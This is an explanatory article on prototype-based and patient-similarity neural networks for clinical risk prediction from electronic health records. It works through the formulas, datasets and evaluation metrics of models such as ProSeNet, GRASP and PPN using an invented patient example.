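# Explaining clinical risk predictions by prototype patients in electronic health records

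## What does it mean to explain a patient's risk by pointing to similar patients?

Clinical risk prediction estimates how likely a patient is to have a later event, such as death, a return to hospital or a new diagnosis, from what the hospital knows about them. Much recent work trains neural networks to do this using electronic health records (EHRs), which store patients' histories of diagnoses, procedures, drugs, tests and notes. These networks usually return only a number, but a smaller group of models also compares the patient with a few fixed reference points called prototypes. The model learns these prototypes during training, and each stands for a type of patient. A new patient's predicted risk depends on how similar they are to the prototypes, and the doctor sees these comparisons as the reason for the prediction.

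### The record and the questions put to it

The invented patient below, a woman of 67, has been in hospital twice.

| | First visit (4 days) | Second visit, 19 days later (9 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 414.01 coronary atherosclerosis; 401.1 high blood pressure | 410.71 heart attack; 038.9 septicaemia |
| Procedures | coronary angiogram | mechanical ventilation |
| Drugs | aspirin, atorvastatin | insulin, noradrenaline |

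Each entry in the table represents the code level of the record, each column the visit level, and the whole table the patient level. The numbers come from the International Classification of Diseases. *ProtoEHR* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with prototypes at all three levels. Its patients from one hospital dataset have much longer records than the one shown here, averaging 2.6 visits with about 40 codes per visit.

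Trained staff assign diagnosis codes for billing after reading the signed notes, and the full set exists only after the patient is discharged. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) warn in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the billing department has little reason to rank the codes correctly by importance.

The standard prediction tasks are narrower than their names suggest. For death, Cai and colleagues give the model every visit except the last and have it predict whether the patient died in that last visit, within 30 days of the one before. For readmission, the model predicts whether the last visit came within 30 days of the previous one, so the invented patient counts as readmitted. Every patient in that task eventually returned, whereas *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) also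 includes patients who never returned and counts them as not readmitted. The length-of-stay task is to sort a visit into one of ten classes, from under a day to over two weeks. The input includes that visit's own codes, which staff finish after discharge, so nobody could run the task in this form at the bedside. The diagnosis task is to predict which of 25 conditions the last visit involved, given the earlier visits and the last visit's procedures and drugs.

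Outcome definitions also differ between papers. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) defines hospital mortality as death during the current stay and predicts it at admission, so its mortality scores are not directly comparable with ProtoEHR's.

Most of these models are tested on the MIMIC databases (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which hold de-identified records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive care from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adults and 49,785 admissions, with 11.5% of the adults' admissions ending in death in hospital. MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019 and also includes emergency patients. Its version 2.2 has 431,231 admissions, of which 2.1% ended in death. *A Machine-Learned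 Comorbidity Index* (2026) reports that 98% of MIMIC-III admissions include a stay in intensive care, against about 16% in MIMIC-IV. The two databases therefore differ a good deal in how sick their patients are. But they come from the same hospital and overlap by four or five years, so good results on both do not show that a model would work anywhere else.

### How a network places patients, and how researchers score it

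A neural network cannot calculate with a medical code such as "414.01", so it replaces each code with a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the prediction. The network then combines the embeddings of codes into one for each visit, and those of visits into one for the patient. If a patient's embedding had only two numbers, one could plot each patient as a dot on paper. Real embeddings have many more, but the idea of distance still applies. The space containing the dots is called the latent space, and its axes are learned in training rather than chosen by clinicians. In this literature, "similar patient" generally means a nearby dot. Two patients who share almost no codes may be close together because their codes tended to precede the same outcome.

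Studies in this field often report two scores, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Recall is the share of deaths that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precision changes as recall rises. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the death rate, so the baseline varies between tasks.

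When an outcome is rare, a model can have a high AUROC but a low AUPRC. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 die, and a model flags 16 of them along with a tenth of the survivors. It has then flagged 98 survivors, so only 14% of the flagged patients die. ProtoEHR's death predictions on MIMIC-IV show the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.892 and an AUPRC of 0.170. For readmission, its AUROC is lower (0.709) but its AUPRC is higher (0.545), largely because readmission is much more common (20.1% of admissions in the 2026 readmission study's MIMIC-IV cohort).

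AUPRC tells a ward more about false alarms than AUROC does, and many researchers conclude that it is the better score when outcomes are rare. However, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that choosing between models by AUPRC can unduly reward improvements in subgroups where the outcome is more frequent, at the expense of other subgroups. It is safest to read both scores. Both measure only how well a model ranks patients, not its calibration, which is whether three in ten of the patients given a 30% risk of death actually die.

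### Reading the risk off the nearest patients

Patient similarity methods are an older, simpler approach related to prototypes, and they don't require a neural network. They search the database for the past patients most like the new one and look up what happened to them.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, did this with 10,059 patients of a Singapore clinic who had diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. They described each patient by 69 variables, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and asked three clinicians to agree on weights for them: 10 for years with the disease, 5 for age, 2 for body mass index. The distance between patients A and B is then

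d(A, B) = √ Σ (wᵢaᵢ − wᵢbᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on variable i and wᵢ is its weight. The program finds the ten patients with the smallest distance. If four of them developed a complication within five years, the new patient's risk is 40%.

This explanation is complete, because the ten patients are the whole calculation and anyone with the table and the weights could repeat it. But the method gave up some accuracy compared with two less readable methods. Its AUROC was 0.718, against 0.764 for a random forest and 0.766 for a support vector machine, though it did better than logistic regression (0.695). Without the clinicians' weights, its AUROC fell to 0.688. Because the method uses ten neighbours, its risk estimate can only move in steps of ten percentage points.

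Using more neighbours improves a risk estimate by making it less noisy, until the added neighbours are not much like the patient. Lee, Maslove and Dubin (2015), in *Personalized Mortality Prediction Driven by Electronic Medical Data*, tested a method called death counting on 17,152 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III. The predicted risk was the death rate among the N most similar admissions. The AUROC was 0.759 with 10 neighbours, peaked at 0.797 with 100 and fell to 0.779 with 500. Lee and colleagues did not check whether a patient's neighbours included her own other admissions, which may have inflated the results slightly. The best estimate used more neighbours than a doctor would read through to understand a prediction.

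Which patients count as similar also depends on the choice of distance. Lee and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two patients' lists of values and ignores their magnitude. Kim and Dubin (2026), in *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity*, give a small example of how this can go wrong. For patients A = (1, 2, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (1, 2, 2), cosine similarity puts B closer to A than C is (0.894 against 0.745), even though A shares two of its three values with C and only one with B.

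One approach learns the similarity weights from the data. It fits a regression that drops variables with little bearing on the outcome and weights the rest by the size of their effects, then fits a separate prediction model for each patient on the people most similar to her. In one simulation with a rare outcome, this raised AUPRC from 0.633 to 0.776. On intensive care data from the eICU database, which spans many American hospitals, AUPRC rose from 0.456 to 0.465, with confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely. The best-performing version used the most similar 20% of patients, so similarity served to select training data and did not produce a short list of cases to show anyone.

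### From neighbours to prototypes

A prototype model compares every new patient with the same short list of prototypes, fixed in advance, whereas a neighbour search draws different people from the whole database each time. When tuning ProtoEHR, Cai and colleagues tried between 2 and 16 prototypes at the patient level. A hospital could in principle have its doctors review all of them before using the model on any new patient, which nobody could do with 10,000 potential neighbours. It would also not have to keep the full database available, a requirement that Fang and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own system.

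The second difference, which is less visible to the user, is that a prototype begins as a point in latent space, whereas Fang's neighbours are real people and the distance to them uses variables a clinician can name. Training moves the point to improve the predictions, and it need not coincide with any real patient. Some models then replace the point with the embedding of the nearest real training case, a step called projection. The user sees that case, called the exemplar, which is a real person with a chart. Without projection, somebody has to decide afterwards what the point represents.

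*Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare* (Rana, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version, ProtoPal, which the electronics company NEC built with a Japanese hospital using check-up results from 92,174 people. Each prototype is a set of ordinary measurements, such as blood sugar and cholesterol, labelled healthy or diseased. For each person, the program finds the smallest sphere that contains prototypes of both kinds and calculates the share that are diseased, giving nearer prototypes more weight. It ranked people's risk better than a Cox model, the standard regression for time-to-event data, for 12 of 17 diseases. Its ranking score was 0.855 against the Cox model's 0.817 for type 2 diabetes, but 0.710 against 0.830 for subarachnoid haemorrhage. These are the developers' own figures for a demonstration system, but they suggest that a small set of reference cases can hold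 much of the information in a large database.

### The case for computing with cases

Supporters make two claims, and one can hold either without the other.

One argument for explaining risk this way is that doctors already reason from similar patients. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Predict and Interpret Health Risk using EHR through Typical Patients*, wanted better predictions for people with few visits or sparse records. They write that their idea came from doctors, who "may compare the patient with typical patients" and decide from similar cases. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, likewise hold that clinicians often recall prototypical cases when they make a judgement, but cite no source for this. In their imagined example, a survival model might report that a patient's risk is intermediate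 because the patient resembles one prototype who died early and another who lived moderately long. They prefer real patients as prototypes, so that the doctor can open the record. Researchers have to ask clinicians to find out what they make of such explanations.

The other claim is about the model, and its main source is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin objects to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has made a prediction. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools of this sort, estimate how much each input contributed to a given output. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model nine times in ten misleads the user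 the tenth time, and the user cannot tell when this happens.

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because race correlates with both, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would get a false idea of what the first model computed. The rule lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the model's actual computation.

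Her alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that people can read its computation. For images, she points to networks that end in a prototype layer. To classify a photograph of a bird, the network compares parts of it with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a label. The user sees the same comparisons that produced the label, so no second method has to reconstruct them. Medical researchers have adopted both the design and the vocabulary. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, promise "faithful, case-based explanations" for heart tracings, and Rana and colleagues call prototype methods "naturally interpretable" in contrast to LIME and SHAP.

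Rudin's argument for prototypes fits health records less well than images. She turned to prototypes for images, where no short list of meaningful variables is available. For structured data with meaningful features, she holds that simple models often predict about as well as deep networks, and her examples are short rule lists and point scores of the kind doctors already use. Diagnosis codes and laboratory values are structured data, so by her reasoning a prototype network for health records should first have to outperform a good point score. Such a network also uses an ordinary neural network to turn the record into an embedding before the prototype layer. A sceptical doctor can read the last step of the calculation but has to trust the embedding, whereas she can check the distances to Fang's ten neighbours variable by variable.

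## How does a prototype layer turn similarity into a risk score?

Ming and colleagues published ProSeNet (Prototype Sequence Network) in 2019. The model applies prototypes to sequences of events, such as the visits in a health record. Once the record has become an embedding, the rest of the calculation is simple enough to follow by hand.

The prototype layer comes from image recognition. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) put one in a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 15 prototypes for the ten digits. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) then introduced ProtoPNet, the kind of bird-recognising network that Rudin points to. Chen and colleagues note that Ming's group applied concepts from both projects to recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one event at a time.

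### From the record to the risk

ProSeNet starts with an encoder, the part of the network that summarises a patient's record as a list of numbers. The encoder updates the list after each event, and the final list is the patient's embedding, z. A heart attack followed by septicaemia can therefore give a different embedding from septicaemia followed by a heart attack, even if the two records contain the same codes.

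The prototype layer holds a few more lists of the same length, one for each prototype. For prototype j, with list pⱼ, it computes the squared distance to the patient and converts this into a similarity:

dⱼ² = Σᵢ (zᵢ − pⱼᵢ)²

sⱼ = exp(−dⱼ²)

A patient whose embedding coincides with a prototype has a similarity of 1 to it, and the similarity falls quickly towards 0 as the distance grows. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results into one score for each outcome. Training sets the weights, but none can go below zero. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

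risk of death = exp(death score) / (exp(death score) + exp(survival score))

Suppose a model with three prototypes has to predict whether the invented 67-year-old woman will die in hospital. Prototype A is a patient who developed septicaemia after a heart attack, B is a patient who recovered from a heart attack without infection, and C is a patient with long-standing kidney failure.

| | A | B | C | Total |
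|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | |
| Similarity | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.08 | |
| Weight for death | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Weight for survival | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | |
| Added to death score | 1.64 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| Added to survival score | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The softmax turns scores of 1.68 and 0.55 into a risk of about 75.5%. In the table, A supplies nearly all of the death score, B supplies the whole survival score, and C contributes very little.

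Each prototype's share can also be expressed as a factor that multiplies the odds of death. With no prototypes, the two scores would be equal and the odds would be 1 to 1. Resemblance to A multiplies the odds by 5.1, resemblance to B by 0.58 and resemblance to C by 1.04, which gives odds of about 3.1 to 1, or a risk of 75.5%. Removing A from the sum and changing nothing else would lower the risk to 37.5%.

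Li and colleagues' network is harder to read because it passes the raw distances to the last layer and allows negative weights. Its prototype for the digit 0 has a weight of −25.66 towards the answer "0", so an image far from that prototype gets a much lower score for "0". The network recognises a 6 largely because the image's distance from the other prototypes lowers the scores of the other digits. ProtoPNet uses similarities instead, so closeness adds to a score. It starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between the prototype and every other species. Later training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "this bird is species A because it is not species B". ProSeNet forbids negative weights, but with only two outcomes, resemblance to a survivor still lowers the predicted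 risk of death because the softmax compares the two scores.

Only the prototypes contribute to the scores, so a patient who resembles none of them gets a risk of 50%, whatever the hospital's death rate. The lowest risk the example model can give is 18%, for a patient identical to B and far from A and C. For the model to predict a risk of 2.1%, the death rate among MIMIC-IV admissions, the survival score would have to exceed the death score by about 3.8. When outcomes are rare, a usable model of this form therefore needs either heavily weighted survival prototypes close to most of its patients or an added constant that sets the starting risk.

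### What training has to prevent

During training, the computer adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the weights to make a total penalty as small as possible. The main part of the total is the prediction error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the woman dies, the 75.5% prediction costs 0.28, and if she survives it costs 1.41. A model trained on this error alone could predict well with prototypes that explain nothing, so ProSeNet's total has four more terms:

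total = prediction error + λ₁ × clustering + λ₂ × evidence + λ₃ × diversity + λ₄ × sparsity

The developers choose the λ values, which set how much each term counts against accuracy.

The clustering term sums every training patient's squared distance to the nearest prototype. It prevents the model from leaving patients far from every prototype. If a patient's squared distances to the three prototypes were 6, 7 and 8, for instance, all three similarities would be below 0.003, and a doctor would learn only that the patient resembles none of the prototypes.

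The evidence term measures the distance from each prototype to its nearest training patient, while the clustering term measures the distance from each patient to the nearest prototype. Without the evidence term, a prototype could drift into an empty region of the latent space and represent no patient, and the clustering term would not increase as long as other prototypes were close to the patients. With the evidence term alone, all the prototypes could end up at the same patient's position.

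Both terms come from Li and colleagues, who tested each by removing it from a network that predicted a car's angle from a picture, trained on 1,859 images. Without the evidence term, the prototypes did not look like real cars when the network converted them to images. Removing the clustering term left prototypes that covered only part of the range of images, and some resembled each other. They judged these results by eye.

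The diversity term adds a penalty for every pair of prototypes closer together than a set minimum distance. Minimizing prediction error does not remove duplicates, because they do not harm the prediction. If the example model had two copies of A, each with a weight of 1.0 for death, the risk would still be 75.5%. But the doctor would see two similar patients who seem to support the prediction independently, when the model had split the weight of one prototype between them.

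Image models often learn duplicate prototypes. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of the ten prototypes for one bird species fall on nearly identical wing patterns. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the prediction error. Late in training, a network tends to pull all the cases of one class towards their average, because this makes the classes easiest to tell apart. The prototypes of that class then converge on the same average. Jia and colleagues argue that a diversity penalty cannot guarantee against this, because the prediction error can outweigh it, so they instead force the prototypes of a class to be at right angles to each other. Prototypes learned from health records may not collapse as readily, but the models that learn them are trained to reduce the same kind of prediction error.

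The sparsity term penalizes the total size of the weights in the last layer, which drives many of them to exactly zero. In the example, three of the six weights are zero. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes the same penalty as a way to have fewer prototypes contribute to each classification. But the penalty acts only on the weights, so a patient close to eight prototypes with non-zero weights still has eight reasons for her prediction. Diversity helps because it is harder to be close to many prototypes when they are far apart. The sparsity term also shrinks the remaining weights, which pulls every predicted risk towards 50% in a model without a starting constant.

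### Tying each prototype to a real case

The evidence term brings a prototype near a real patient but rarely exactly onto one. Projection closes the gap, and the program repeats it every few training cycles:

pⱼ ← the training embedding z with the smallest distance to pⱼ

After this step the prototype and the exemplar are the same point, so the similarity used in the calculation is the new patient's similarity to that one real person. In ProtoPNet the replacement must also come from the prototype's own class. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) calls this step "a defining feature" of the model family derived from ProtoPNet. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) also uses it, with prototypes that are combinations of findings taken from real patient records.

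Li and colleagues used a decoder instead of projection to show what a prototype looked like. The decoder is a second network that turns an embedding back into an image, and they added a penalty for poor reconstructions during training. This worked for digits 28 pixels wide, but Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. They used projection instead, and report that removing the decoder made training easier and improved explanations and accuracy.

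A decoder would have a further drawback for health records, because it would produce the record of a patient who never existed. Bektaş and Gönen prefer real patients but accept synthetic prototypes if, for example, their laboratory values are within plausible ranges.

Projection can change the predictions because it moves the prototypes after training. Suppose it moves prototype A by a distance of 0.1. The woman's distance to A was 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) and is now between 0.35 and 0.55, depending on the direction of the move. Her predicted risk is then between 73% and 78%.

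Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about the size of this effect in ProtoPNet. If each prototype moves only a little compared with its distance from the image, and some further conditions hold, no class score shifts in the harmful direction by more than

Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. A correct answer stays the same if the two highest scores were at least 2Δ apart. For ten prototypes per class, 2Δ is at least 13.9, so the guarantee covers only images that the network classified with a wide margin. It also concerns the winning label and not the probability, which is what a clinical risk model reports. And it rests on ProtoPNet's own similarity formula, a logarithm of the distance, so it does not carry over to ProSeNet as it stands.

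After projection, ProtoPNet refits the last layer's weights with the encoder and prototypes held fixed, which can recover some of the lost accuracy. Even so, *ProtoSolo* (2025) reports that both ProtoPNet and a newer image model classified birds more accurately when trained without projection.

### Shortening and editing the prototypes

A real exemplar includes details that the model ignored. Li and colleagues' decoder drew all its prototype cars in the same average colour, and they concluded that colour had not mattered for judging the angle. If the prototype had been a real red or blue car, a user could not have told whether its colour mattered. The problem is larger with a prototype patient, because her record may contain a hundred codes while the encoder's output depends on only a handful of them.

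ProSeNet deals with this by shortening its prototypes to their key events. The program compares each prototype with whole training sequences and with versions that leave out some events, looking for a short sequence whose embedding is still close to the prototype. If removing aspirin and a routine angiogram from prototype A's record barely changed the embedding, the doctor would see only "heart attack, septicaemia, mechanical ventilation".

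A record of 40 events has about a trillion possible shortened versions, so the program cannot try them all. According to *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), ProSeNet uses a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time without revisiting earlier choices. The work still grows with the square of the sequence length, so a record ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. The method may be feasible only for short sequences, according to the review. It is hard to apply to MIMIC-IV patients with about 40 codes per visit.

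Shortening also weakens the prototype's link to a real patient, because the prototype becomes the embedding of a fragment and no patient had exactly that history. The full chart is still available, but the model may embed it elsewhere in the latent space.

Because the prototypes are few and easy to read, experts can change them. *ProtoSteer* (2019) describes an interactive tool in which experts inspect and criticise ProSeNet's prototypes and add their own. The system then updates the model incrementally. To add a prototype, an expert supplies an example sequence, whose embedding can then be added to the prototype layer. The update matters because every prototype affects the balance of the scores. Deleting B from the example model without retraining would raise the woman's risk from 75.5% to 84%, although nothing about her had changed.

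In the tool's case studies and expert interviews, which covered vehicle fault logs and the sentiment of written texts, experts' changes made the prototypes more concise at similar accuracy. The 2024 geosciences review describes a ProSeNet experiment in which people without machine-learning training saw a target sequence, such as a sentence, and picked the most similar prototype from a set containing the model's choice and some random ones. When enough of them disagreed with the model, the researchers changed the prototype by hand.

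Reading a sentence takes no medical training, so this is weak evidence that the same procedure would work on patients. When Rana and colleagues described their Japanese check-up system in 2026, they were still extending it to accept corrections from medical staff. An expert's edit also changes only which cases the model compares patients with. The encoder still determines how close a patient is to those cases, unless the update retrains it as well.

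### When the calculation is readable

Li and colleagues claimed only that their design lets people "partially trace the path of classification". People can trace it from the embedding onward, and a prototype layer does not guarantee even that. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototype models for medical images, concludes that comparison with prototypes does not in itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. Interpretability depends on how the developers constrain the prototypes, ground them in data and validate them. Of the 101 papers the survey analysed closely, only 26 give the user an explicit explanation by cases or parts of images. In the others, the prototypes stay hidden inside the network or are used only during training. Three conditions make ProSeNet's version of the calculation readable.

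**The prototypes are few.** If a model predicts death with a dozen prototypes, a doctor has at most a dozen comparisons to check for each patient. ProtoPNet's bird model, by contrast, has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species, and nobody would review them all. Le and colleagues warn that too few prototypes miss some of the variety among patients, while too many produce redundant explanations that overwhelm the user.

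**Projection ties each prototype to a real case.** In many models, a "prototype" is instead the average of a group of embeddings, which may help the network organise its latent space but corresponds to no patient's record. A developer can still show the doctor the nearest real patient, but the doctor then judges similarity to that patient, while the model computed similarity to the average.

**The prediction depends on the similarities alone.** Le and colleagues point out that some prototype models have a second pathway from the encoder to the output that bypasses the prototypes. If such a pathway added 1.0 to the woman's death score, her risk would rise from 75.5% to 89%, but the doctor would still see the same three patients with the same similarities. The similarities should also come from a fixed formula such as exp(−d²). Some models train another network to compare patients, and then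 even a doctor who knew both embeddings could not work out why two patients count as alike.

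## How are whole patients, or parts of their records, made into prototypes?

Models for medical records make their prototypes in several ways, and most of these models drop at least one of the three conditions that make ProSeNet's calculation readable. *GRASP* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) groups similar patients and uses each group's average as a prototype. PPN (Progressive Prototypical Network), by Yu and colleagues, uses real patients. ProtoPatient, introduced in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022), works with admission notes and learns one prototype for each diagnosis. MEDIC, by Karolczak and Stefanowski, uses short combinations of test results and other findings.

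| Model | What a prototype is | Few prototypes? | Tied to a real case? | Prediction from similarities alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | Average of a group of patients | Depends on the setting | No | No |
| PPN | Real patient near the centre of a group | Yes, 6 to 16 | Yes | No |
| ProtoPatient | Learned point for one diagnosis | One per diagnosis, 1,266 in all | No | Yes |
| MEDIC | A few findings from a real patient | Yes, 8 to 14 | Yes | Yes |

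### Groups of similar patients

GRASP is an add-on for existing risk models, meant to help with patients whose records contain little information. The existing model, called the backbone, turns a patient's record into an embedding. GRASP then finds a group of patients with similar embeddings and mixes information from the group into the patient's own embedding.

Zhang and colleagues use groups, which can differ in size, because no fixed number of neighbours suits every patient. If a patient with a common condition has 50 close matches, a search for the nearest six leaves out 44 of them. A patient with a rare condition may have only two close matches, so the same search also returns four patients who are not much like her.

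The program forms the groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with K points, assigns each patient to the nearest point and moves each point to the average of its patients. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The final averages, called centroids, are GRASP's prototypes. During training, the program repeats the clustering for every batch of patients.

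To place a patient in a group, GRASP takes the dot product of the patient's embedding with each centroid, adds random noise, and picks the group with the highest score. The noise lets patients be assigned to other groups while the early groups are unstable. Because the dot product does not measure distance, the chosen centroid may not be the nearest one. For example, a patient at (1, 1) scores 2 with a centroid at (1, 1) and 5 with a centroid at (3, 2), so without noise GRASP would choose the second group even though the patient is exactly at the centre of the first.

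A further network then mixes each centroid with those closest to it, since neighbouring groups may have characteristics in common. If g is the resulting list of numbers for the patient's group and h is her own embedding, the prediction is

s = αg + (1 − α)h

risk = σ(w · s)

Here w is a list of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. GRASP calculates α from both g and h, so the balance between them differs between patients.

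Suppose α is 0.4 for the invented 67-year-old woman, w · g is 1.0 and w · h is 2.0. The total is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.6, which gives a risk of 83%. Three-quarters of the total comes from her own embedding, and a doctor could not learn anything about that part from a description of the group.

Zhang and colleagues found that α, the weight given to the group, averaged about 0.4 in a dataset of 662 people with chronic kidney disease. This was true whatever the cause of death, so the group usually had the smaller weight. α was lowest for people who died of heart disease, stroke or peritonitis and higher for those who died of cancer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to acute illnesses progressing quickly and differently in each patient, which leaves fewer useful comparisons.

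The group's numbers do not describe a real patient either, because the centroid is an average. Mixing it with other centroids moves it further from any patient's record.

The groups may not be stable. PyHealth, an open-source library of health prediction models, includes a version of GRASP that redoes the clustering for each batch when making predictions, starting from random points, and leaves the random noise switched on. A patient's predicted risk can therefore depend on which other patients are in the batch, and can differ between two runs on the same batch. For hospital use, Zhang and colleagues suggest clustering the whole dataset once and saving the centroids. The model would then use the same groups for every new patient, but the noise would still have to be switched off to make predictions repeatable.

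### Prototypes for missing data and better accuracy

*PRISM* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses GRASP's approach to handle missing measurements. About 75% of the values in its MIMIC-IV data are missing, because hospitals do not run every test at every visit. Programs usually fill a gap with the patient's last result, or with a typical value if the patient never had the test. Two patients can then look alike only because the program filled in the same value for both.

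PRISM calculates a confidence for each value. The confidence falls as the last real measurement gets older. If the patient never had the test, it depends on how often the test appears in the dataset as a whole. PRISM then uses the confidences when it compares two patients:

similarity = 1 / ((1 − ζ)D + ζU)

D is the average squared difference between the two embeddings, ζ is a learned weight, and U is a penalty for uncertainty. U is the average of exp(1 − C) × exp(1 − C′) over all the features, where C and C′ are the confidences in the two patients' values. For example, if D is 0.2 and ζ is 0.5, the similarity is 1.67 when every value has a confidence of 1 (U = 1), but only 0.26 when every value has a confidence of 0 (U = 7.4).

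A doctor might well want this correction in any prototype model, because ProSeNet's similarity formula does not account for how much of a record is guesswork. But PRISM's own prototypes would explain little. Its 256 prototypes start as centroids and are then altered by a graph network. PRISM mixes the patient's prototype with her own embedding and passes the result through two more networks to get the risk. It meets none of the three conditions. Zhu and colleagues present the prototypes as an indirect way to fill in missing data. When they discuss interpretability, they point to a different part of the model, which shows how much attention each test received.

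Yuan, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Prototype-Driven Patient Representation Enhancement for Disease Prediction*, also use prototypes to improve other models. Their method, RPPRE, gives each disease class core, intermediate and peripheral prototypes, so that both typical and unusual patients have reference points. It aligns patients with these prototypes using a contrastive loss, a training penalty that pulls matching embeddings together and pushes others apart. Yuan and colleagues added RPPRE to seven backbone models and judged it by how well those models predicted disease.

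Le and colleagues define prototype learning as any approach with explicit reference structures that summarise patterns shared by some cases. GRASP, PRISM and RPPRE all fit this definition, whether or not their prototypes explain anything.

### Typical patients

PPN also begins with K-means, but it then uses the real patient whose embedding is nearest each centroid as a prototype. Yu and colleagues tried between 4 and 28 prototypes and found that more did not always help. They chose 6 for a kidney disease dataset, 16 for predicting sepsis and 8 for predicting death in MIMIC-III, which are small enough numbers for a doctor to read every prototype patient's chart.

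In PPN, a small recurrent network summarises the history of each test, such as albumin or blood pressure, in 32 numbers. The patient's embedding is a table with one row for each test and one more for fixed details such as age.

The clustering ignores whether patients died, because Yu and colleagues wanted the prototypes to represent subtypes of patients, and patients of the same subtype can have different outcomes. Choosing prototypes separately from patients who died and patients who survived could miss these subtypes.

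The outcome still affects the prototypes indirectly. The encoder learns to predict death, so patients at high risk tend to end up near each other before the clustering starts. One of PPN's training penalties also pushes the prototypes towards different predicted risks. For two prototypes with predicted risks y and y′, it adds

y log y′ + (1 − y) log(1 − y′)

This comes to −0.33 if both risks are 90%, and −2.08 if one is 90% and the other 10%. Training minimises the total, so it favours the second pair. In the kidney dataset, the death rates of the groups around the six prototypes ranged from 9.5% to 76.1%. PPN's clustering step does not use the outcomes directly, which is the only sense in which its prototypes are "unrelated to outcomes", as Yu and colleagues put it.

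The encoder keeps changing during training, so a prototype's stored embedding goes out of date. After each pass through the training data, PPN replaces every prototype with the current embedding of the nearest patient. ProSeNet uses the same projection step, but less often. After 10, 30 and 50 passes, PPN also repeats the clustering and selects a new set of patients.

When the program selects new prototype patients, the later layers may apply weights they learned for the old ones. Suppose the first prototype was a woman with diabetic kidney disease. If a young man with a different disease took her place in the list, the model would apply the weights learned for similarity to her to similarity to him. The program therefore pairs old and new prototypes to minimize the total distance between partners. It then holds the encoder and prototypes fixed for several passes while the later layers adjust.

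To make a prediction, PPN computes the cosine similarity between the patient and each prototype. It then combines these similarities with the patient's own test results. Written out for each prototype, the calculation is

score = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₖcₖ + constant

and the sigmoid turns the score into a risk. Here sⱼ is the similarity to prototype j. The formula looks like ProSeNet's, but in ProSeNet the number that multiplies each similarity is a fixed weight. In PPN, cⱼ is a weighted combination of the new patient's own test embeddings, with a separate set of weights for each prototype.

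Resemblance to a prototype can therefore raise one patient's risk and lower another's. Suppose two patients both have a similarity of 0.8 to prototype A and 0.3 to prototype B, and the constant is zero. For the first patient, c is 2 for A and −1 for B, so the score is 1.3 and the risk is 79%. For the second, c is −1 for A and 1 for B, so the score is −0.5 and the risk is 38%. A doctor would see the same two exemplars and the same similarities for both patients, and could not tell from them why one patient's risk was twice the other's.

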